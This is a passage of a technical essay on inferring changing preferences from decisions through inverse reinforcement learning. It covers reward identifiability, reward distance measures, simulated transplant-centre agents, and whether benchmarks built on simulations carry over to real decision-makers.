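| New: (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9) | 95% | 5% |

These are the late and early weights of the first example's invented centre, which swapped its priorities completely. The swap could not be detected from these records. On the new pair, an estimate with the wrong weighting has a KL divergence of 2.7.

Real features are rarely tied this exactly, but a near-tie is almost as bad. If the difference in waiting time were always 0.02 larger than the difference in severity, the two weightings' predictions for an evenly matched pair would differ by about 2.5 percentage points. Under the two-standard-error rule used earlier for held-out decisions, we would need about 6,400 such pairs to tell the weightings apart.

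Options that the decision-maker almost never picks cause a similar problem. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The program goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

A softmax agent occasionally chooses B or C, so in principle its choices reveal which of the two it prefers. But suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, alpha is 20, and a method has swapped the rewards of B and C. The method's KL divergence is 0.0003 with all three options on offer, which would look like near-perfect recovery, but 6.0 with only B and C on offer.

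A low error on test data therefore doesn't guarantee that acting on the estimated reward is safe. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about learned rewards in general. A test set can only show that a reward is accurate on similar data, but a program that optimises the reward will move into situations the data did not cover.

### One change in behaviour, several explanations

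A learner's weights can differ at every decision, which makes them much harder to determine. The agents in the liver experiment chose between two patients at a time, so each decision has a single log odds. Knowing all 500 log odds exactly would give only 500 equations for a belief trajectory with 4,000 unknowns (eight weights at each of 500 decisions). Many wrong trajectories would therefore have a KL divergence of zero on the recorded pairs. With a simulated agent, it is easy to test an estimate on many pairs of patients at each moment, which would rule out most of these trajectories.

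Testing on many pairs would still not show why the choices had changed. Suppose two patients differ by 0.3 in severity, and the sicker one's chance of getting the organ rises from 60% to 80%. Each row of this table is enough on its own to explain the rise.

| What changed | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on severity (alpha is 10) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Alpha (weight is 0.46) | 2.9 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the belief about the weight (mean is 0.46, alpha is 10) | 1.7 | 0 |

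In the last row, the centre's average belief stays the same throughout. The centre explores at first because it draws its weights from a wide range, and stops exploring as it becomes certain. In the middle row, behaviour changes only because of choice noise. I-SPI, one of the older methods in the liver experiment, assumes that all change has this cause.

The first row has two possible explanations. The centre may have learned that transplants do more good for sicker patients than it had thought, or it may have come to care more about sicker patients without changing its beliefs about them. The model of Hüyük and colleagues treats every change in the weights as a change in belief. The choices alone cannot confirm that, so an observer would need other evidence, such as a run of surprising results just before the change.

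More varied cases separate some of the explanations. A change in alpha scales all the weights by the same factor, so if the apparent weight on severity triples while the one on waiting time stays the same, noise alone can't explain the change. Exploration can be detected when the patients are very different. If they differ by 1.0 in severity, the early centre picks the sicker one 79% of the time under either of the first two explanations, but only 60% of the time under exploration, because it often draws a negative weight.

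The same confusion arises between individuals. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) considers two migrating birds that both prefer flying south to staying put. One almost always flies south and the other often strays, so a method that assumes both are equally random may infer different preferences. The paper's model assigns each recorded journey one of several rewards and one of several "temperatures" (the inverse of alpha). The fit to 140 yearly journeys by 79 white storks favoured four rewards and three temperatures.

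Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long journeys can reveal both the rewards and the temperatures, under several conditions. One condition is that every reward is centred and normalised, which sets the scale by convention, so a stork that cared half as much about everything would appear to have twice the temperature. Their model also keeps the reward and the temperature fixed for the whole journey, so it doesn't apply to an animal that learns along the way.

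### What an assumption about time adds

To recover rewards that change, the observer has to assume something about how they change. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, begin with how little can be said otherwise. They study tasks in which an action affects the next situation, or state. Given the agent's probability $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, all the rewards that would produce this behaviour have the form

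$$r_t(s,a) = \ln \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\nu_t$ can be any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended. There are infinitely many such functions, so infinitely many reward histories fit the behaviour perfectly.

They then look for the reward history with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval until no constant reward can explain all the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the fewest possible switches and that the computing time grows only polynomially. They also study a second assumption, that the rewards are built from a small number of features, and use approximate methods for that case.

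The fewest-switches assumption suits a centre that changed its practice when a guideline came out. It suits a gradual learner poorly, because the true history then has a switch at nearly every decision. Even when the assumption fits, several histories can tie for the fewest switches. The method also needs the action probabilities at each moment, or good estimates of them, and a single record doesn't provide these. It also assumes a fixed level of randomness, so if the agent became less noisy, the algorithm would infer a change in the agent's preferences.

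### What different kinds of data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of the reward an observer could determine from unlimited data of various kinds. Some of its results are below.

| Data | What the observer still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Choices of a softmax agent with known alpha | Potential shaping and redistribution |
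| Choices of a perfect optimiser | Anything that leaves the best actions the same |
| Noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour | Rewards for events that can't happen |
| Noiseless comparisons between short pieces of behaviour | At least the overall scale as well |

Potential shaping means adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so shaping doesn't affect which plan is best. In a contextual bandit, the next context doesn't depend on the choice, so shaping adds the same expected amount to every option, and this constant cancels in the softmax rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the shaping result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also can't determine rewards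 in cases that never occur.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a treatment leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. The treatment has an expected reward of 5 for an agent that values X at 10 and Y at 0, and also for one that values X at 0 and Y at 10. Both will choose it over a safe alternative worth 4. If a better drug raises the chance of X to 90%, the expected rewards become 9 and 1, and only the first agent still chooses the treatment. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the result, the data may give no information about the reward of any action whose consequences have changed. This problem does not arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as it does in the liver model.

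The noisy comparisons in the table are more informative than the noiseless ones. A person who picks the better of two options 95% of the time probably sees a bigger difference between them than one who picks it 60% of the time. A noiseless judge always picks the better option, so their choices reveal only the order. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

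All these results take the decision rule as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer has to infer the rule too. They call the rule a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.

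For any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A surgeon who always treats the sickest patient might want to help the sickest and be good at it. The surgeon might instead want to harm them but always choose the action that least serves that aim, or want nothing and act from habit. If a planner and a reward produce some behaviour, the opposite planner with the opposite reward produces it too. This also holds for the softmax rule, where reversing the signs of both alpha and the weights leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers rule out the reversed solution by assuming that alpha is positive.

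When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The habit explanation is about as short as possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of human biases and values is longer. Reversing both parts of that account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't rule out the opposite values either. They admit that the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily.

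The conclusion is less of a problem for a transplant centre than it sounds, because few people would object to assuming that surgeons aren't trying to harm their patients. But that assumption comes from knowing about surgeons, and no amount of allocation data could supply it. Subtler cases are harder to settle by assumption. A centre that gives few organs to older patients may prefer younger patients, or it may wrongly believe that older patients do badly after a transplant. A softmax model would put a negative weight on age in both cases.

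### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Belief error counts differences between the true and estimated weights even when they have no effect on choices. Suppose a method in the liver experiment had used an alpha of 10 instead of the true 20 and matched the stationary agent's probabilities perfectly. Its weights would be twice the true ones, and its belief error would equal the sum of the true weights' absolute values. From the published figures, that sum is at least 0.52, so the method would score worse than the baseline, which doesn't use the data.

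Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes constants and potential shaping. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between them over a chosen collection of cases, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in harmless ways and 1 if they are exact opposites. This makes it a pseudometric, because two different rewards can be at distance 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives this as the reason pseudometrics suit the task.

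When the features of a linear reward vary independently and by the same amount, $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. The table compares three estimates when the true weights are 0.6 on severity and 0.1 on waiting time. The last column shows which patient each estimate ranks higher in the new pair from the earlier example, where the true weights rank the sicker patient higher.

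| Estimated weights | Belief error | EPIC distance | Favourite in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | Sicker patient |
| 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Healthier patient |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | Healthier patient |

Belief error ranks the second estimate above the first, although the first always has the right favourite and the second doesn't.

The result depends on the collection of cases. If severity and waiting time were tied in all of them, all three estimates would have an EPIC distance of zero. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a broad collection that includes every realistic case. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC then evaluates a learned reward on cases unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. That objection is fair if those cases could never happen, but the test is supposed to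 find inaccuracies in cases that could.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also ignores redistribution. Its developers prove that a small STARC distance limits how much reward someone could lose by optimising the wrong reward, and that a large one means substantial losses are possible. They show that EPIC gives neither guarantee under their definition of loss, although Gleave and colleagues had proved an upper limit on loss under a different definition. Unlike EPIC, STARC requires knowing how actions affect what happens next.

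Neither distance can replace KL divergence, because both ignore scale. If alpha really is 10, the estimate of 1.2 and 0.2 gives the sicker patient in the new pair a 99.8% chance instead of 95%. The estimate's EPIC distance is zero, but its KL divergence on that pair is 0.10.

### When choice probabilities are enough

If the aim is to describe or predict behaviour, the choice probabilities are the right target, and it doesn't matter that several sets of weights could have produced them. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and colleagues give the general rule that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked. Hüyük and colleagues say their own method describes how an agent is "effectively behaving" and does not identify its real intentions.

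Kong and colleagues, who imitate the later part of a learner's record, gave up on recovering the exact weights for this reason. They instead use predictive regret, the average reward lost by following the recovered policy rather than the best one, over cases drawn from the same source as the record. In the example with tied features, both weightings have zero predictive regret on the recorded kinds of patients, but a policy using the wrong weighting would lose 0.30 on the new pair.

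A low KL divergence is enough for an auditor who wants to know how likely a centre was to choose each candidate in the cases it faced. It is also enough for predicting the next few organs, provided the patients are similar and the centre isn't changing quickly. To claim that one feature mattered more than another, the auditor also needs a record in which the features varied separately. In their analysis of the real transplants, Hüyük and colleagues divide the size of each weight by the total size of all the weights. This removes the problem of scale, but it can't separate the effects of features that vary together.

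If a method will be used to predict what a centre would do under a new allocation rule or with a new kind of patient, the researcher should test it on such cases. They can pause a simulated agent and compute its true choice probabilities for pairs of patients that were not in the record. Giving one patient's waiting time to another would break the link between severity and waiting time. Removing the agent's favourite candidate would show whether the method ranks the others correctly. The researcher should report the KL divergence on these cases separately from the overall average. They also need a clinician's help to exclude impossible patients, such as someone on dialysis with a healthy person's creatinine level.

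If someone plans to optimise the estimated reward, for instance by having a program allocate organs, a test on a few new cases isn't enough, because optimisation may lead the program to cases where the estimate is wrong. They would need a small distance between the estimated and true rewards across everything the program might encounter, and a separate argument that the centre's choices reflected what it wanted rather than its mistakes.

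## Do results on simulated agents hold for real decision-makers?

A researcher who tests a method on simulated agents also writes the generator, which consists of the reward parameter, learning rule and choice rule that produce the agents' decisions. A method whose assumptions match the generator has an advantage that it may not have with real people. The liver experiment shows signs of this. In causal inference, where researchers have argued about such tests for longer, choosing a method by its results on simulations built on real data has sometimes been worse than choosing at random. Findings about how much data a method needs are more likely to hold for real people than findings about which model of learning is best.

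### Settings the agents and methods shared

Hüyük and colleagues gave B-ICB the agents' own alpha (20) and noise level (0.10), which nobody could supply for a real transplant centre. Every method also fitted a weighted sum of the same eight features that determined the agents' rewards.

The noise level sets how fast a Bayesian learner becomes certain. Suppose an agent's belief about one feature's weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent then sees the results of ten patients who each have a value of 1 on that feature. The standard deviation falls to 0.03 if the noise level is 0.1, but only to 0.16 if it is 0.5. If B-ICB were run with a noise level of 0.1 for a centre whose true level was 0.5, the beliefs it inferred for the centre would settle far too early.

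The ranking of the two new algorithms also depends on which simulated agents the researcher includes. B-ICB had the lowest belief errors for the Bayesian learners, and NB-ICB had the lowest for the scripted agents. Averaged over all seven agents, B-ICB's belief error is 0.148 and NB-ICB's is 0.158. But the greedy agent is nearly a copy of the optimistic one, and the stationary agent never changes, so a researcher interested in change could reasonably leave both out. NB-ICB's average error is then lower, at 0.151 against 0.159 for B-ICB.

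### How many agents broke the assumptions?

Hüyük and colleagues reply that their two algorithms still did best even though, for every agent except the sampling one, all the methods used an incorrect model of how the agent forms and updates its beliefs. If so, the algorithms must be fairly robust.

This is partly right, but the agents differed less than it implies. The optimistic and greedy agents update their beliefs just as the sampling agent does and differ only in how they turn a belief into a choice. That difference shrinks as an agent becomes more certain. The stationary agent also fits B-ICB's model, as a Bayesian learner that was certain from the start. Only the three scripted agents break B-ICB's learning rule.

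NB-ICB doesn't assume a learning rule that an agent could violate, and its prior gives more probability to slow, steady drift. The stepping agent was therefore its hardest case, and its good result there is the best evidence of robustness in the main experiment. The claim that both algorithms did best is true for belief error but not for KL divergence, where B-IRL beat NB-ICB for four of the seven agents.

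### The test with quadratic rewards

Hüyük and colleagues also tested what happens when the methods are wrong about the reward. They gave the agents rewards based on the squares of age, INR and weight difference, and left the other five features alone. The methods still assumed a weighted sum of the original features. These are some of the published belief errors:

| Method | Stationary | Sampling | Optimistic | Greedy | Stepping | Linear | Regressing |
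|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ICB | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| NB-ICB | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.223 | 0.226 | 0.140 | 0.204 | 0.179 |
| B-IRL | 0.125 | 0.213 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 0.398 | 0.244 |
| CP-IRL, 5 periods | 0.344 | 0.384 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.304 |
| Baseline | 0.663 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.543 | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.332 |

One of the two new algorithms did best for every agent except the stationary one, where B-IRL had the lowest error, at 0.125 against B-ICB's 0.188. B-IRL correctly assumes constant weights for that agent, but the assumption was also correct in the main experiment, where B-IRL lost with an error of 0.252 against 0.120. B-IRL's model of the reward became wrong between the two experiments, but that probably doesn't explain why its error halved.

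A more likely explanation is that a few runs failed. B-IRL's reported spread across the five runs fell from 0.24 to 0.01, while B-ICB's rose from 0.03 to 0.11. Four B-ICB runs with an error near 0.14 and one near 0.38 would produce its published figures. If runs did fail, the stationary agent's results in both experiments are weak evidence about which method handles a wrong reward model better.

The stepping and linear columns also have a problem. The uniform and true weights are 0.663 apart in this test, so no fixed estimate can have an average error below about 0.33 for the stepping agent, by the same argument as in the main experiment. B-IRL produces a fixed estimate, yet its published error for that agent is 0.222.

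The two columns may have been swapped. Swapping them back removes the impossible figure and gives B-ICB, NB-ICB and B-IRL larger errors for the stepping agent than for the linear one, as in the main experiment. NB-ICB is the best method for both agents either way. But after the swap, its error for the linear agent would be 0.140, below the 0.166 that the best fixed estimate could reach. That would mean NB-ICB followed some of the drift, which the main experiment gave no evidence of.

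The difficulty of this test depends on how the features were scaled. If age runs evenly from 0 to 1, its correlation with its square is 0.97, so a linear method loses very little. But if weight difference runs evenly from -1 to 1, its correlation with its square is zero, and a linear method can't detect its effect. Belief error is also an awkward measure here, because it compares a method's weight on age with an agent's weight on age squared. KL divergence would have been fairer, but Hüyük and colleagues report only belief error for this test.

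They defend linear rewards by arguing that real allocation scores, such as MELD, are linear in the patient's features. But the MELD formula in their paper is linear in the logarithms of creatinine, INR and bilirubin, so a rise in creatinine from 1 to 2 adds as much to the score as a rise from 2 to 4. A linear method would fit MELD-based decisions well if it used the logarithms, and less well if it used the raw measurements.

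### What none of the agents did

The simulated agents used only information that was available to the methods. Real surgeons also use information that isn't in the record, which can make a constant policy look like a changing one. Suppose a centre always puts a weight of -0.3 on frailty, which isn't recorded, and no weight on age. In the early years, each patient's frailty score is half their age score. Later, because different patients are joining the list, the two scores are equal. A method given only age would estimate its weight at -0.15 early on and -0.30 later, so age would seem to have become twice as important even though the centre's priorities never changed.

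The simulated agents didn't learn from colleagues either. A real centre might give more weight to severity after its surgeons attend a conference. B-ICB can explain a change in belief only through the results of the centre's own transplants, so it would infer that sicker patients had surprisingly good results when they hadn't. This error would then affect its estimate of the true reward parameter. NB-ICB would handle this case better because it doesn't need to explain why the belief changed.

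Each simulated record came from one agent, but the national record combines many centres. Suppose some centres pick the sicker of two patients 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. If the first group's share of transplants grows from a quarter to three quarters, the national rate rises from 60% to 80%. A method that treats the country as one decision-maker would infer learning, even though no centre changed how it chose.

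The agents that learned from rewards also received each reward before their next decision. A real centre may wait years to find out how long a patient survives, and it makes many more decisions in that time.

A researcher could give simulated agents any of these properties, some of them easily, but nobody knows all the ways in which real centres differ from the agents.

### The same dispute in causal inference

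Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments have a similar problem. A patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so researchers never observe both outcomes for the same person. To test their methods, they often take real patients' records and simulate both outcomes.

In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues examined the most popular of these tests. CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the expected effect of a treatment on people with given features. The test uses 25 features of 747 premature infants from a study of specialist child care. TARNet, a neural network, had a reported average error of 0.88 on it, compared with 3.8 for causal forest, a method based on decision trees. Curth and colleagues wanted to know why the gap was so large.

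Part of the answer is in the formulas for the simulated outcomes. If $x$ is a child's features and $\beta$ the weights on them, the expected outcomes are

$$\text{untreated: } \exp((x+A)\beta) \qquad\qquad \text{treated: } x\beta - \omega$$

where $A$ and $\omega$ are offsets. The treatment effect is the second minus the first, a straight line minus an exponential curve. TARNet estimates the two outcomes and subtracts, whereas causal forest estimates the effect directly. Estimating the effect directly helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, and here it isn't.

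Curth and colleagues then added the untreated outcome to the treated one, which simplified the effect to $x\beta - \omega$. The children and their features stayed the same. Causal forest now did best throughout, and almost all the other conclusions about which methods were better also reversed.

The average errors were also misleading, because a few extreme versions of the test dominated them. The simulated versions use different weights, and across 100 of them the standard deviation of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. The extreme versions were also the least realistic, since the treatment would have done some children enormous harm. In the versions where effects varied little, the tree-based methods did better than the neural networks.

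Curth and colleagues still think simulated outcomes are useful, especially for finding out why methods perform differently, because a researcher can change one thing at a time. They recommend comparing methods that differ in only one respect. The liver experiment doesn't quite do this, because B-ICB and B-IRL differ in their computations as well as their assumptions about learning, and B-IRL's computation may sometimes have failed. Running B-ICB's own computation with learning switched off would show how much of its advantage comes from modelling the learning.

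In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue that synthetic experiments are essential for understanding what causal methods can do. They accept that such tests are often biased, because researchers usually design them hoping their own method will win, and because a simulation can include only what its designer knows how to model. But they blame this on how researchers use synthetic data, particularly the habit of testing a method only where all its assumptions hold.

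Poinsot and colleagues also warn against relying on a few runs. They examined RealCause, a program that learns to imitate a real dataset and then generates new ones with a known treatment effect. On the data about premature infants, they reproduced its published error of 0.17, against a true effect of 4.02. Rerunning it on the same version of the data with 20 different random seeds gave an average error of 0.38 and a maximum of 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the data, the average was 0.95 and the maximum 9.45. The ranking of the tested methods also changed, and the best method in one run could be among the worst in another. The liver experiment used five runs per agent, which is too few to rank methods that are nearly tied.

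This defence of synthetic experiments is convincing but limited. A simulation can show that a method fails under known conditions, and there is often no other way to find out. But to use a simulation to choose a method for a particular real dataset, the methods must rank in the same order on the simulated data as they would on the real data.

### Can a simulation pick the best method for real data?

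Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018) tested this directly in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, using data from a 1970s American job-training programme that had assigned people to training at random. In that trial, training raised earnings by $1,794. Economists have long used these data to test methods designed for use without a randomised control group, by replacing the trial's control group with people from a general survey.

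Advani and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, each with 100 trainees and 1,900 survey respondents, and applied seven estimation methods to every sample. Because they knew the effect from the trial, they could work out which method was really best. They then asked whether a researcher with only one of these samples could have found that method by simulation.

They tried two kinds of simulation. The placebo design labels some untreated people as treated, so the true effect is zero. The structured design fits a statistical model to the sample and generates new data from it. For comparison, they used a bootstrap, which redraws people from the sample with replacement, and a random choice of method. The table shows how much worse the chosen method was than the best one, as a percentage of the best method's bias or mean squared error. In the second test the true effect was exactly zero, and in the third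 the researchers assigned the treatment themselves.

| Test | Measure | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect from the trial | Bias | 3,067% | 3,766% | 1,000% | 1,184% |
| Effect from the trial | Squared error | 18% | 16% | 8% | 142% |
| Effect exactly zero | Bias | 30% | 42% | 10% | 19% |
| Effect exactly zero | Squared error | 23% | 32% | 17% | 94% |
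| Treatment assigned by researchers | Bias | 594% | 670% | 972% | 522% |
| Treatment assigned by researchers | Squared error | 260% | 90% | 276% | 683% |

For bias, both kinds of simulation did worse than a random choice in all three tests. The percentages in the first row are so large partly because the best method's bias was only $16. The placebo design led to an average bias of about $500, compared with about $200 for a random choice. For squared error, which combines bias and random variation, the simulations did much better than a random choice, but the simpler bootstrap beat both in two of the three tests.

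The simulations reproduced the random variation of each method quite well, but not its bias. Advani and colleagues explain that a method's bias depends on how its assumptions fail in the real data, so a simulation that doesn't contain the same failure can't show it.

The reasoning applies to inferring preferences too. Suppose a flexible method has no bias and a variance of $\sigma_F^2/n$ with $n$ decisions, while a stricter method has a smaller variance, $\sigma_S^2/n$, but a bias of $b$ when its assumptions are wrong. If the simulated agents satisfy those assumptions, the bias disappears and the stricter method wins. With real data, the flexible method has the lower squared error whenever

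$$|b| > \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2 - \sigma_S^2}{n}}$$

If the variances $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are 4 and 1, a bias of 0.077 is enough to reverse the ranking with 500 decisions, and 0.035 is enough with 2,500. So a stricter method that does better on simulated agents becomes a riskier choice as the record of real decisions gets longer.

Simulations can pick the worse of two methods almost every time. In one artificial example, Advani and colleagues made outcomes more variable for treated people than for untreated people. The placebo design draws its "treated" people from the untreated group, so its simulated data lacked this difference. It picked the better method in only 1.9% of 1,000 samples, and the structured design in 3.0%. When the two groups were equally variable, the figures were 97.6% and 100%.

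In the liver experiment, splitting the record into periods worked badly because each fit had too few choices, so the estimates varied too much at random. The same should happen with real centres that choose about as consistently as the agents. B-ICB did better than NB-ICB for Bayesian learners because it makes stronger assumptions, which those agents satisfy. Surgeons may not satisfy them, which could bias B-ICB's estimates, so it would be unwise to expect the same advantage with surgeons.

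### When the model of the person is wrong

A real centre won't follow any method's assumptions exactly, so it matters whether small departures from them cause small or large errors in the estimated weights.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the assumed model of human choice can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred weights. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they construct a hypothetical person whose choice rule is arbitrarily close to the assumed one, measured by KL divergence in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. This person's behaviour differs from the assumed model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues note that real people are unlikely to have such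 biases, and the theorem doesn't cover discrete choices, such as one between two patients.

Their second result is more encouraging. If $w$ is the true set of weights and $\tilde w$ the inferred one, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde w - w \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{real choice rule},\ \text{assumed choice rule})\big]$$

This KL divergence compares how the person really chooses with how the method assumes someone with the same weights would choose. It is not the test score from the liver experiment. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the probability of a choice changes as the weights move. If the divergence is 0.01, the typical error in the weights is at most 0.14 when $c = 1$ and at most 1.4 when $c = 0.01$. The larger limit is too loose to be useful for weights like those in the liver experiment.

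The proof requires $c$ to be positive for each individual choice, but in the liver model $c$ is zero because a choice between two patients depends on only one combination of the eight weights. The bound therefore gives no guarantee. Averaging over many varied pairs might restore the guarantee, but not if two features always vary together.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged their surroundings or were still learning the task. In each case, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. One experiment used data from ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers fitted a single policy to all ten people's moves and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more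 of this policy into a model of near-perfect play, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

Some features of the test weaken it as evidence about real people. The "human" was a fitted policy that averaged over ten players, and each improved model moved directly towards that policy, whereas a researcher improving a model of surgeons can't be sure of moving in the right direction. The test also involved inferring only one number.

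Other simulations suggest that using the wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an observer that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed the softmax rule. It found that the harm from using the wrong model greatly outweighed the differences between one bias and another. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer that assumes the softmax rule concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

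*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studied the mistake that matters most here, treating a learner as someone who already knows what to do. A simulated person moved around a 5-by-5 grid with two rewards, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. There were 25 possible combinations of rewards, so an observer with no evidence would give the right one a probability of 4%. After watching a learner make 181 attempts, an observer who assumed a constant policy gave the right combination a probability barely above 4%. An observer who assumed the person was learning did about as badly when the person's policy was in fact constant.

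Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less harm. The learners differed in a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far the results of an attempt affect the value of earlier moves. When the true setting was 0.5, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the right combination a probability of at least 20%. This gives some support to methods such as B-ICB, which may be useful even if real centres learn somewhat differently from the way the method assumes.

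Giles and Chan also found that a learner can reveal more than an expert, if the observer has the right model. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer their taste in fruit from their choices. A learner who presses the first button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they like apples and switch if they don't. If a liked fruit is worth 1, a disliked one is worth -1 and alpha is 1, the chance of pressing it again is 73% for a learner who likes apples and 27% for one who dislikes them. But the observer needs to see which fruit came out, and in the liver problem the rewards are hidden.

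Ignoring learning appears to matter to quite different degrees in the grid and liver experiments. For the sampling agent in the liver experiment, B-IRL estimated the choice probabilities almost as well as B-ICB, although its weights were less accurate. The two experiments used different measures and different tasks. The learner on the grid had to discover where to go as well as what the rewards were worth, and it chose much more randomly. Neither experiment establishes how much ignoring learning would matter for a real transplant centre.

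In the grid experiment, an observer who wrongly assumed a constant policy did worst on the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour became more stable. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording their choices. That practice works for a laboratory study of what people want, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know how a transplant centre's decisions changed while the centre was learning.

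## How can a simulated test be tied to the real data?

A score on simulated agents is more informative about a real transplant centre if the agents choose much as the centre does. Statisticians and cognitive scientists have developed checks that use the real record to choose better agents and reject bad ones. These checks can show that a method doesn't work on data like the centre's, or that a model of the centre is wrong, but they can't show that the centre actually uses the inferred weights. Outside evidence, such as the date of a known policy change, can help show this, but the examples so far give only moderate support.

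### Fitting, simulating and fitting again

Real centres may not share the weights and alpha that Hüyük and colleagues gave their agents. A check called parameter recovery uses values estimated from the real choices instead. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, which concerns a psychological test of automatic associations, describes it in four steps:

1. Fit the model to the real choices.
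2. Simulate new choices from an agent with the fitted parameters.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices.
4. Compare the two sets of estimates.

If the estimates are close to those from the first fit, a record of this kind contains enough information to find parameters of roughly that size. For a changing centre, the researcher would simulate each choice with the weights fitted for that date. They could also calculate the KL divergence, because the simulated agent's true choice probabilities are known from the first fit.

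Recovery can reveal a bias and suggest its size. Suppose the estimated weight on severity is 0.40 in the first fit and averages 0.32 in the second fit over many simulations. The method seems to shrink weights by a fifth, so the centre's real weight may be nearer 0.50.

The check is less good at revealing that a method has smoothed over a sudden change. Suppose the centre's weight on severity jumped overnight, and the method blurs every change as a bell-shaped moving average would. The first fit will show a gradual rise, so the simulated agent will change gradually, which is easier for the method to follow. The average error in the second fit will be about 40% of the error in the first, so the method will look more than twice as accurate as it was on the real record. The researcher should therefore also simulate an agent whose weights jump.

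*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends simulating over the range of values that the real data suggest, because a parameter may be recoverable in one range but not another. In its example, simulated people chose 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. Estimates of alpha were most accurate when its true value was between 1 and 10. Very high values are hard to recover because they produce almost the same behaviour. If two patients' rewards differ by 0.2, an agent with alpha at 40 picks the one with the lower reward about once in 3,000 decisions, and an agent with alpha at 80 does so about once in nine million, so 500 such decisions are too few to tell the agents apart reliably.

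*Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* follows this advice, using 5,000 simulated agents whose parameters lay within the range of the real participants'. The correlations between true and recovered values were above 0.80. A method that halved every weight would still have a correlation of 1, but the halving would show up in a plot of the recovered values against the true ones, which Wilson and Collins recommend. They also recommend checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones were not. For example, because creatinine and dialysis tend to go together in the liver records, a method might overestimate the weight on creatinine whenever it underestimates the weight on dialysis.

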